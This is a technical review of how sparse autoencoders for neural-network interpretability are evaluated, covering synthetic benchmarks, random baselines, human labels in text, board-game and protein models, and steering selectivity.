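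Korznikov and colleagues scored each true feature by its highest cosine with any latent's direction and used 0.8 as the threshold for a close match. They tested two versions of the data, one in which every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs and one in which the frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to about three in a million. One of their designs, TopK, keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number.

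| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four explained about 71%, so explained variance did not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

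The figure of 7–9% gives every feature equal weight, however rare it is. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The most common 8% make up about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% make up nearly 99%. Missing a feature that occurs three times in a million inputs is also excusable. But rarity can't explain the failures when all features were equally common, where TopK recovered nearly everything from the same data. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on how many units can be active for each input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

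They also ran the four designs on *SynthSAEBench* and reported the average of the features' best cosines (MMCS).

| Design | MMCS, 20 active latents | MMCS, 100 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it came first in the benchmark's own experiments, which did not include TopK. Dictionary size may be part of the reason. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to represent four features on average, and if four features are at right angles to one another, no direction can have a cosine above 0.5 with all of them. An average of 0.83 therefore requires many more latents than the benchmark recommends. The training settings also differed. The ranking of designs on synthetic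 data thus depends on choices that have little to do with the features.

### How an incorrect autoencoder can reconstruct better

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when the limit on active latents is too low, an autoencoder with the correct features does not have the lowest reconstruction error. Because training rewards reconstruction, it can then favor incorrect features.

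Suppose two features, A and B, are at right angles and each have a strength of 1. B is present in 80% of the inputs that contain A, and the autoencoder may use only one latent on each of these inputs. A correct latent for A leaves B out, so its squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. A latent that points halfway between A and B can reconstruct both perfectly when they occur together, and its lowest possible error when A occurs alone is 0.5. Its average error is then only 0.1, so training will favour the mixture.

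Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on data with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions. The feature directions were all at right angles, so there was no superposition, and an average of 11 features were active at a time. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents learned every feature correctly. They then trained another with a limit of five active latents and compared it with a correct autoencoder, built from the true features and given the same limit. The trained autoencoder's latents mixed several features, but its mean squared error was 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one. With limits of one or two, the trained autoencoders explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

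A smaller experiment suggests that poor training does not explain the mixed latents. It used five features, with two active on average and one correlated with the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the autoencoder at the correct solution and set the limit to 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the correlated feature.

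Researchers often compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction against the number of active latents. Such a plot could make a method that found exactly the right features look worse than its competitors wherever the limit on active latents was below the true number of active features. Nobody knows that number for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to estimate it for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by measuring how strongly the latents' directions overlap with typical activations. Their results suggested about 200 active latents, which is also roughly where sparse probing worked best. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100.

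Korznikov and colleagues set the limit to the true average, so a limit that is too low cannot explain their results. Their features were uncorrelated too, but they overlapped heavily. In *SynthSAEBench*, the small dictionary also favors mixing features, because one latent can reduce the error on several features that have no latent of their own.

### Partly random autoencoders on a language model

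When the true features are unknown, researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests, such as whether a single latent predicts a concept. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines to check whether autoencoders with random parts would also pass these tests. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which computes the latents' activations, and a *decoder*, which holds their directions.

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
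- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction can change, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The autoencoders have 73,728 latents and were trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B. The interpretability test used two language models. One described each of 200 latents from the texts that activated the latent most, and the other used the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best baseline 0.87. The table gives the other results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would score 0.50 on the probing tests. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people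 speak there.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Across two models and several layers, the fully trained autoencoder did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders and that the usual tests are therefore insufficient. "Match" is too strong, because their headline comparisons use a different baseline for each test and no baseline does well on everything. In those comparisons, the baseline scored 0.69 against the trained autoencoder's 0.72 on probing, and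 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen latent can learn a good deal, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that value. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can learn freely, and the interpretability and probing tests use only the encoder's output. Chanin confirmed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions among the latents of a trained autoencoder. Probing accuracy stayed at 0.86 and interpretability at 0.79, but a causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. High probing and interpretability scores are therefore no evidence that a latent's decoder direction is right.

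The frozen encoder, whose weights are not trained, is the fairest baseline for those two tests, and it did worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. But a single latent still predicted a concept with 64% accuracy on average, so a trained autoencoder's 72% should be compared with 64% rather than 50%.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on the activations of trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the larger models, latents from the randomised versions often scored about as well for interpretability as latents from the trained ones. The latents from randomised models mostly responded to one token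 or a few. A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so a latent can detect the token, and a description such as "fires on the word *dog*" predicts it well. In the trained models, latents in later layers depended less on particular tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average interpretability score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

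### Using known features to test the benchmarks

Researchers can also use known features to check directly whether an indirect test works. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked three tests from *SAEBench*, the suite of autoencoder tests that also measures absorption. He trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, using each of its five designs with seven different numbers of active latents. He also built an *oracle*, which has the true directions and exact activations of the 4,096 most common features. He then recreated each test with synthetic features as the concepts.

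- *Sparse probing* predicts whether a feature, or a combination of two or three, is active from a few latents.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four related features, then switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the other three.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier for one feature on data where an unwanted feature always accompanies it. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted feature and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

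A good test should rank the autoencoders roughly by how well they recover the true features. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each test's scores with MCC and F1 across the 35 trained autoencoders, for features that the oracle includes.

| Test | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
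| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. It tracked MCC more closely than it tracked F1, even though MCC depends on directions and the probe uses only activations. Chanin attributes this to the probe's adjustable threshold, which F1 lacks.

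But probing for single features with 16 latents hardly distinguishes good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Nearly all the trained autoencoders had an accuracy above 0.99, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test uses equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. Unit G from the dog photographs, for example, would have an accuracy of 0.995 on such a set, although half its firings on the original photographs are wrong. Combinations of features are harder to predict, which may be why probing for them distinguished the autoencoders better.

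SCR failed more seriously. With ten latents switched off, the usual setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect oracle. With 500 switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse. One likely reason is that a good autoencoder represents the unwanted feature with only one or two latents, so the test also switches off other latents, some of which may carry information the classifier needs.

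As a negative control, Chanin also scored the tests on rarer features outside the oracle's 4,096. An autoencoder's ability to predict these features should not reflect how well it has learned the common ones. Sparse probing mostly passed this control, but TPP correlated more strongly with MCC on the rarer features than on the ones the autoencoders were supposed to learn.

These results partly depend on the synthetic model. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants with different feature frequencies or strengths. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and in two variants sparse probing failed the negative control, with correlations of about 0.7. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so these figures are imprecise. Results from a real model also count against SCR and TPP. When Chanin trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, both scores, measured with 500 latents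 switched off, fell during training, which would suggest that training made the autoencoders worse. He recommends against using SCR or TPP.

The other tests in the suite need natural text or a real language model, so this method cannot check them. Chanin also counted a test as successful if it tracked either MCC or F1, which is generous because an autoencoder can do well on one and badly on the other.

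### Are synthetic features too simple?

In all these experiments, each feature adds a fixed direction to the activation, scaled by the feature's strength. Real features may not work this way. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. A critic could therefore object that the experiments use a kind of data that language models do not produce.

*SynthSAEBench* answers that sparse autoencoders assume exactly this structure. The benchmark is a minimum requirement, because a design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they do not. This is a good reply on linearity, and it weakens the common excuse that sparse autoencoders do poorly on language models because the features there may not be linear. The supervised probes show that the synthetic task is feasible, as does TopK's recovery of 99.9% of the features in the version with equal frequencies.

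But synthetic data can be easier in one respect and harder in others. Its directions are random, whereas a trained network could arrange its directions so that features that often occur together interfere less. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main job, real neurons may also need much less untangling than these synthetic activations. *SynthSAEBench* sets the overlap between features to resemble that of a billion random features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but acknowledges that nobody knows the right number of features, amount of correlation or depth of hierarchy. A failure on this data is a reason to doubt a design, but the exact recovery rate, whether 8% or 43%, doesn't carry over to a language model.

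The researchers also go too far when they locate the bottleneck in the autoencoders and "not in the representation hypothesis". Their results show that autoencoders can fail even if every feature is linear, which leaves open whether the features of language models are linear. The autoencoders could be flawed and the hypothesis could also be false.

Some of the patterns also hold on language models, where Matryoshka autoencoders do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit does the reverse, and supervised probes beat latents. The researchers knew of these patterns when they designed the benchmark, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The results for TopK did not carry over. It was by far the best design on the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, but on Gemma-2-2B its partly random versions came about as close to the fully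 trained one as those of the other designs did to theirs.

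## How do trained networks score against human labels, and do the scores predict interventions?

Labelled text can show whether a language model has a unit for the past tense, and interventions can show whether changing that unit changes the tense of the model's writing. Mueller and colleagues ran both tests on the same latents. Most latents followed only one labelled concept, but changing a single latent often shifted several concepts.

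### Sentences with four known concepts

The sentences came from a grammar that fixes four concepts in each one. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three, and subject area has four (news, science, fantasy and other), which makes 11 yes-or-no labels. For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007.

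Mueller and colleagues also varied the correlation between two labels, "positive" and "science". They over-sampled positive sentences about science until the correlation in the training data reached a chosen level, up to 1. The labels were not correlated in the test sentences, so a unit that had learned a blend of the two would score lower. They chose the best latent for each label on the training sentences and measured its correlation with the label on the test sentences.

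They trained four kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Two were familiar designs, Top-K and the standard autoencoder, which they call *ReLU*. The other two were *SpADE*, which sets each latent by the distance between the activation and a learned point, and *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from differences between the activations of two sentences.

For comparison, they added public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, and supervised probes with one classifier per label.

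The probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC, here the maximal-match average over concepts), usually by a wide margin, until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. Among the autoencoders, the sparse shift and Top-K designs did best, although Top-K was weaker on positive sentiment. The public autoencoders did about as well as the best autoencoders trained on the grammar's own sentences. Sparse shift autoencoders beat the public ones on Pythia but not on Gemma.

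Scores for probes and SpADE held steady up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then fell. If nearly all science sentences are positive, a probe for science can reduce its training error by also responding to positive words, which lowers its score on the uncorrelated test sentences. The MCC of sparse shift autoencoders did not fall even at a correlation of 1. The results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated the past tense with the passive voice, except that the public autoencoders were far better at finding the past tense. They recommend training probes when the concepts to look for are already known.

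### About ten latents for each concept

Each probe predicted its own label almost perfectly and stayed at chance on the other concepts, so each label could be predicted from a weighted sum of the model's activations. Missing information therefore does not explain the autoencoders' lower MCC.

Of the four DCI scores, disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every autoencoder, but completeness was low. Each latent that helped to predict a concept mostly helped with only one, but the information about each concept was spread over many latents. The *k*-sparse probe results are consistent with this. The probes levelled off at about ten latents, except on the ReLU design, where they were still improving at 50.

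The ten latents for a label as simple as "fantasy" may be due more to the label than to the autoencoder. The grammar expresses each subject area through a list of words, so an autoencoder that gives "dragon" and "wizard" separate latents has represented the sentences sensibly, even though no latent covers the whole label. Tense is harder to explain this way, although verbs also differ from one another.

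The ReLU autoencoders were hardly sparse. On Gemma, about half their latents were active at a time, compared with 0.6% for Top-K. They explained 99% of the variance, compared with 78% for Top-K, so a researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction would have picked the ReLU autoencoders, even though they spread concepts more widely.

### Board positions

Networks trained on board games can be scored against labels that are free of error and much more numerous. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Both models received only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that their activations encode the position on the board. Each label records whether a particular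 piece is on a particular square, which gives 768 labels for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game. One of their two scores, *coverage*, finds the highest F1 that any latent reaches for each label and averages these values across labels, so it is a maximal-match average with F1 in place of correlation. A latent counts as firing when its activation exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. They tried ten fractions from 0 to 0.9 and kept the best.

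*Board reconstruction* lets several latents share a label. For each label, Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to list every latent that was correct at least 95% of the times it fired. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a piece was on a square whenever any latent listed for that label fired, and computed F1 for the whole board. A latent that detects a knight on f3 in only one common opening is useful here, even though it misses most knights on f3.

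The table gives the best result for each method. The baseline is an autoencoder trained on the same model with random weights.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Supervised probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

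We would expect this gap between coverage and reconstruction if concepts are split across several latents. The latents jointly identify most of the pieces, but few labels match a single latent well. The probes show that the autoencoders still lose some of what the model encodes.

A unit that fired on every position would score an F1 of about 0.40 on Othello, which is above the random-model baseline and not far below the trained network's coverage of 0.52. Over a full game, the board is about half full on average, so each player's discs occupy a given square in roughly a quarter of positions, giving this unit a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. The unit could not contribute to board reconstruction, which requires 95% precision, so the reconstruction scores are much stronger evidence than the coverage score.

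When Karvonen and colleagues doubled the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192, coverage and reconstruction both rose, while the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction error showed no difference. They count this in favour of their scores. But a larger dictionary has an advantage on any average of best matches, so the rise in coverage may overstate the improvement.

The choice of labels also affected the scores. The latents usually tracked pieces relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned", rather than by colour. A perfect latent of this kind would be wrong or inactive on Black's turns, half the total, if it were scored on all positions against "the white king is pinned". Karvonen and colleagues knew about this pattern from earlier research, so they avoided the problem by using only activations from just before White's move. Someone working with natural text might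 never notice an equivalent mismatch.

Researchers still use such models as a test bed. For example, *From States to Dynamics* (2026) looks for rule violations in a model trained on Othello.

### Protein annotations

Biologists have labelled proteins for decades, so protein models are one of the few places where researchers can score thousands of latents against hundreds of expert labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on the six layers of one such model, ESM-2, expanding each layer's 320 numbers into 10,240 latents. They compared the latents with 433 annotations from the Swiss-Prot database, such as binding sites and *domains* (stretches of the chain with a distinct structure or function).

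Ordinary F1 works badly here because the annotations are much coarser than the latents. One latent fires on two particular positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else. Its precision is 1, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 is 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per amino acid but counted recall per domain:

adapted recall = (domains in which the latent fires correctly at least once) / (all domains)

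The latent then has a recall and an F1 of 1. The change suits landmark detectors, but it also makes high recall easy to get by chance. A unit that fires on a random 1% of amino acids will fire at least once in a domain of 300 amino acids 95% of the time. If such domains make up 30% of all amino acids, the unit's adapted F1 is 0.46, compared with 0.02 for ordinary F1. When the annotation is rare, the random unit's low precision keeps its score low.

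Simon and Zou tried five firing thresholds for each pair of latent and annotation and kept the best. A pair counted as a match if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 of the original neurons. The latents covered up to 143 annotations, compared with 15 for the neurons. As a baseline, they shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the process. The resulting latents matched no biological annotation, though hundreds of them detected particular amino acids.

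The shuffled baseline is good evidence that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. The comparison with neurons is less clear. There were 32 times as many latents as neurons, and 25% of the latents matched, against 14% of the neurons. Simon and Zou also rescaled each neuron so that its lowest value became 0, so a neuron that marks an annotation with strongly negative values counts as inactive there. And these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, the model's running total between layers, where even Linsefors expects superposition.

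An annotation can match a latent with an F1 above 0.5 and still describe it incorrectly. Three latents matched the annotation for the beta barrels (protein sheets rolled into tubes) of one family of receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.79 and 0.61. Only the first was specific to that family. The other two fired on beta barrels in general, but the narrower annotation was the only one they matched.

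A more recent study, *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, reports that the more positions at which a mutation silences a latent matched to a functional annotation, the more function the protein loses in laboratory tests. The test results are outside the annotation database and the latents were learned without them, so the finding supports the matches independently of the labels.

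### When the labels are incomplete

Annotators can miss some occurrences of a concept or not label it at all, and these omissions affect the scores differently.

Suppose a unit detects a rare concept perfectly, but the annotators missed a random 30% of its occurrences. The unit's correct firings on those inputs count as false alarms, so precision and IoU fall to 0.70, F1 to 0.82, and the correlation to 0.84, while recall stays at 1 and AUROC hardly changes. Every perfect unit for this concept would fail a strict cut-off such as the 95% precision rule used for the board games.

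If the concept is missing from the list altogether, the effect depends on what the score averages over.

| Score | Effect of leaving out a concept that units track |
|---|---|
| Maximal-match average over concepts, *R*², completeness | Describes only the listed concepts, so the omission is invisible |
| Maximal-match average over units, soft matching | Too low, because units that track the concept have no good match |
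| Disentanglement, modularity | Too high for a unit that mixes a listed concept with the missing one |
| Side effects of an intervention | Too low, because nobody measures the change in the missing concept |

Mueller and colleagues found disentanglement among four concepts, which did not include sentence length. A latent that responds both to science and to long sentences would therefore look pure in their data. A high disentanglement score with four concepts is much weaker evidence of purity than the same score with four hundred.

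In biology, most units have no label to match. Swiss-Prot annotations matched fewer than 20% of the latents across the layers of ESM-2. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that another database, of short functional patterns in proteins, had only about 350 entries in 2025 because each entry requires laborious experiments.

Some apparent errors were gaps in the labels. One of Simon and Zou's latents fires on a single amino acid in a pattern called the Nudix box. One protein that strongly activated it had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix pattern for it. Simon and Zou say that such false positives "often" point to missing annotations, but they support this with a few selected cases and give no count. Checking a random sample of false positives against an independent source would provide an estimate of how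 often annotations are missing, which could then be used to correct the precision estimate.

For latents without any annotation, a language model wrote a description from example proteins and then predicted the latent's activation on new ones. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. A latent's score on this test had almost no relation to how well it matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), which suggests that many unmatched latents follow a regular pattern. But the test proteins over-represented strong activations, and a description that is too broad can still score well on such a sample.

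Other researchers treat unmatched latents as research leads. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, propose that latents that help predict a protein's properties but have no known function may point to unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports latents associated with heat-resistant antibody fragments. Some fire on parts of the protein already known to stabilise it, and others on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. These interpretations are hypotheses until someone tests them in a laboratory. Without such tests, anyone could excuse any poor score by claiming that the unit tracks something real that nobody has labelled.

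### Changing the matched latents

*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it processes a text to influence what it does next. Mueller and colleagues took the latent that best matched each label, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the model continue. They left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place so that any effect came from the latent. To measure the effects, they trained a probe on the model's final layer and recorded how much the probe's score for each label changed.

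They summarised these changes in two ratios:

selectivity of a latent = (effect on its own label) / (sum of its effects on the labels of other concepts)

independence of a label = (effect of its own latent) / (sum of the effects on it of other concepts' latents)

Selectivity is the absolute size of a latent's effect on its own label, divided by the sum of the absolute sizes of its effects on labels of other concepts. Other values of the same concept are left out. If the latent for "science" changes science by 4, "positive" by 2 and "past tense" by −1, with no other effects, its selectivity is 4/(2 + 1) = 1.33. Selectivity has no upper limit. A latent that shifted every label equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, because each label is compared with seven to nine labels of other concepts.

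| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

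Steering usually raised the intended label, but it also moved many others. For a latent with a selectivity of 0.29, the unwanted effects add up to 3.4 times the intended one, so the average unrelated label moves 38–49% as much as the target. At a selectivity of 0.84, the best mean in the table, the average unrelated label moves 13–17% as much. Some individual labels did better, with independence up to 1.67. Correlated training data does not explain the side effects, because the scores were often no worse at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1.

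Mueller and colleagues conclude that correlational scores do not predict steering. The scores certainly do not predict how selective steering will be, since disentanglement was high for all these autoencoders. But they were of some use for comparing designs. Top-K and sparse shift autoencoders had the best MCC, and ReLU had the lowest or tied for the lowest selectivity and independence in every column. This agreement is only suggestive because it rests on three designs.

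The strength of the steering may also matter. Steering at five times the highest activation takes the model well outside anything that occurred in training, and weaker steering might have had fewer side effects. The probe also measures what the final layer encodes, which is close to the model's output but not the same as the text it writes. The text did change in some examples. Raising a science latent in Gemma led it to continue "Once upon a time," with a story about a girl with a congenital heart disease.

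Each latent has its own side effects, which don't come from interference between latents. Mueller and colleagues tested for interference by steering two latents separately, adding up the two effects on a label, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both at once. At strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation, the sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00.

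Additivity was close to inevitable for the sparse shift autoencoders, because their latents and the probe are both at the final layer, and a linear probe's response to two added vectors is always the sum of its responses to each. The other autoencoders were in the middle of the model, with several nonlinear layers before the probe, so their additivity is an empirical finding. If effects add up and grow in proportion to the change, a researcher who has measured them could cancel an unwanted shift in sentiment by adjusting the sentiment latent at the same time.

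### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Steering might work poorly because the autoencoder is flawed or because the concept is impossible to change cleanly in that model. To distinguish these causes, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, first build the best dictionary they can from labels and use it as the standard.

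Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". Earlier research had identified the parts of the model that do this and three properties of the prompt that those parts depend on: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each property, such as "the recipient is Ann", Makelov and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. To change the recipient from Ann to Eve, they subtracted Ann's direction and added Eve's. They counted an edit as correct if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted activations from a real prompt with Eve as the recipient.

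With an autoencoder, they removed one active latent and added another, choosing the pair in one of two ways. The first method ranked latents by F1 with the relevant label, such as "the recipient is Ann". The second ignored the labels and searched for the pair that brought the activation closest to the one from the prompt about Eve. They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because replacing the whole activation would succeed even if the autoencoder had not separated the concepts.

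Standard autoencoders were much worse than the supervised dictionary. Top-K and *gated* autoencoders came close to it, especially when the search ignored the labels. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. An autoencoder with random, fixed directions did far worse. Edit accuracy therefore separates trained from partly random autoencoders more clearly than the probing tests of Korznikov and colleagues did.

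Here, a good match with a label did help to find latents that control behaviour. Several choices made the task easier than Mueller and colleagues' steering. Makelov and colleagues trained these autoencoders only on prompts of this kind, let the Top-K version use three active latents for three known properties, and edited parts of the model known to handle the names. They also added latents at the strength those latents would have in a real prompt. Autoencoders trained on general web text did worse, and in an earlier version of the paper (2024), edits using them often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect.

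The earlier version also shows that an autoencoder can miss a concept the model uses, so a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. In one part of GPT-2, the recipient's name and the repeated name affect the answer about equally, but the autoencoders found latents for many recipients and few repeated names. The recipients' directions were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, latents for the repeated names began to appear.

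This method requires a good deal of prior research to find the right properties, and it applies most easily to sentences built from a template. Since people choose the properties, a dictionary that divides the task differently may score lower than it should. The search that doesn't use labels reduces this problem, but the chosen properties still determine the target of every edit.

### Why a unit can detect a concept without controlling it

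A latent can match a label perfectly but have no effect on the output if later layers don't use its direction. If ten latents carry a concept, changing one may have little effect because the other nine still determine the output. Timing also matters because a language model processes the current word to predict the next one, so a unit that recognises "New" has a different function from one that produces "York".

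*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured the difference with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens a latent would promote most, found with the *logit lens*, which multiplies the latent's direction by the model's output weights.

- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among those 20.
- The *output score* measures how likely the highest-ranked of the 20 becomes when the latent is strongly increased after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

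Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Raising its activation moderately did not make the model write "primary", and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising its activation produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

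A latent with an input score of 0 can still detect something. The "hair" latent, for example, may fire reliably on words that tend to come before "hair", and a correlation with the right label would reveal that. Arad and colleagues show that the tokens a latent responds to usually differ from those it promotes. They did not compare steering with a latent's correlation with human labels, so their result explains how a latent could do well on one and poorly on the other, but it does not measure how often this happens.

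Selecting latents by output score made steering more successful. The generated text contained an average of 0.5–0.6 of a latent's top tokens without selection and 1.1–1.4 with a strict threshold. Part of that gain is expected, because the output score already measures whether the latent promotes those same tokens. The AxBench benchmark is a more independent test because another language model rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives average AxBench scores on Gemma-2-9B, where higher is better.

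| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as first reported by AxBench | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Best supervised change to the activations | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Selecting latents improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, relative to Arad and colleagues' own rerun. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the figures AxBench first reported. Removing a latent also appears to remove the concept paired with it, in which case the selected latents are scored on an easier set of concepts than the other methods are. Asking the model for the concept in a prompt still works about twice as well as using the selected latents.

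Choosing latents by their effects does not make them selective either. When Mueller and colleagues picked latents by their estimated influence on the final-layer probe instead of their correlation with the label, the intended effects grew, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Selecting for large effects does not penalize side effects.

Protein models show the same gap between detecting a concept and controlling it. Simon and Zou raised the activation of several latents on a single glycine, one of the 20 amino acids, in a short sequence. The three latents with the highest F1 for "glycine", between 0.86 and 0.995, changed the prediction only at that position. Three others fire on glycines that recur at every third position, as they do in collagen, and raising them also made glycine more likely three positions further on. All six latents detect glycine, but scoring them against the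 label "glycine" alone would favour the three with the more limited effect.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the latents with the strongest statistical match to a behaviour were not the best set to steer with. Latents whose directions lay close to that of a supervised probe had similar effects to one another, so adding these neighbours to the selection can recover parts of a concept that the autoencoder has split.
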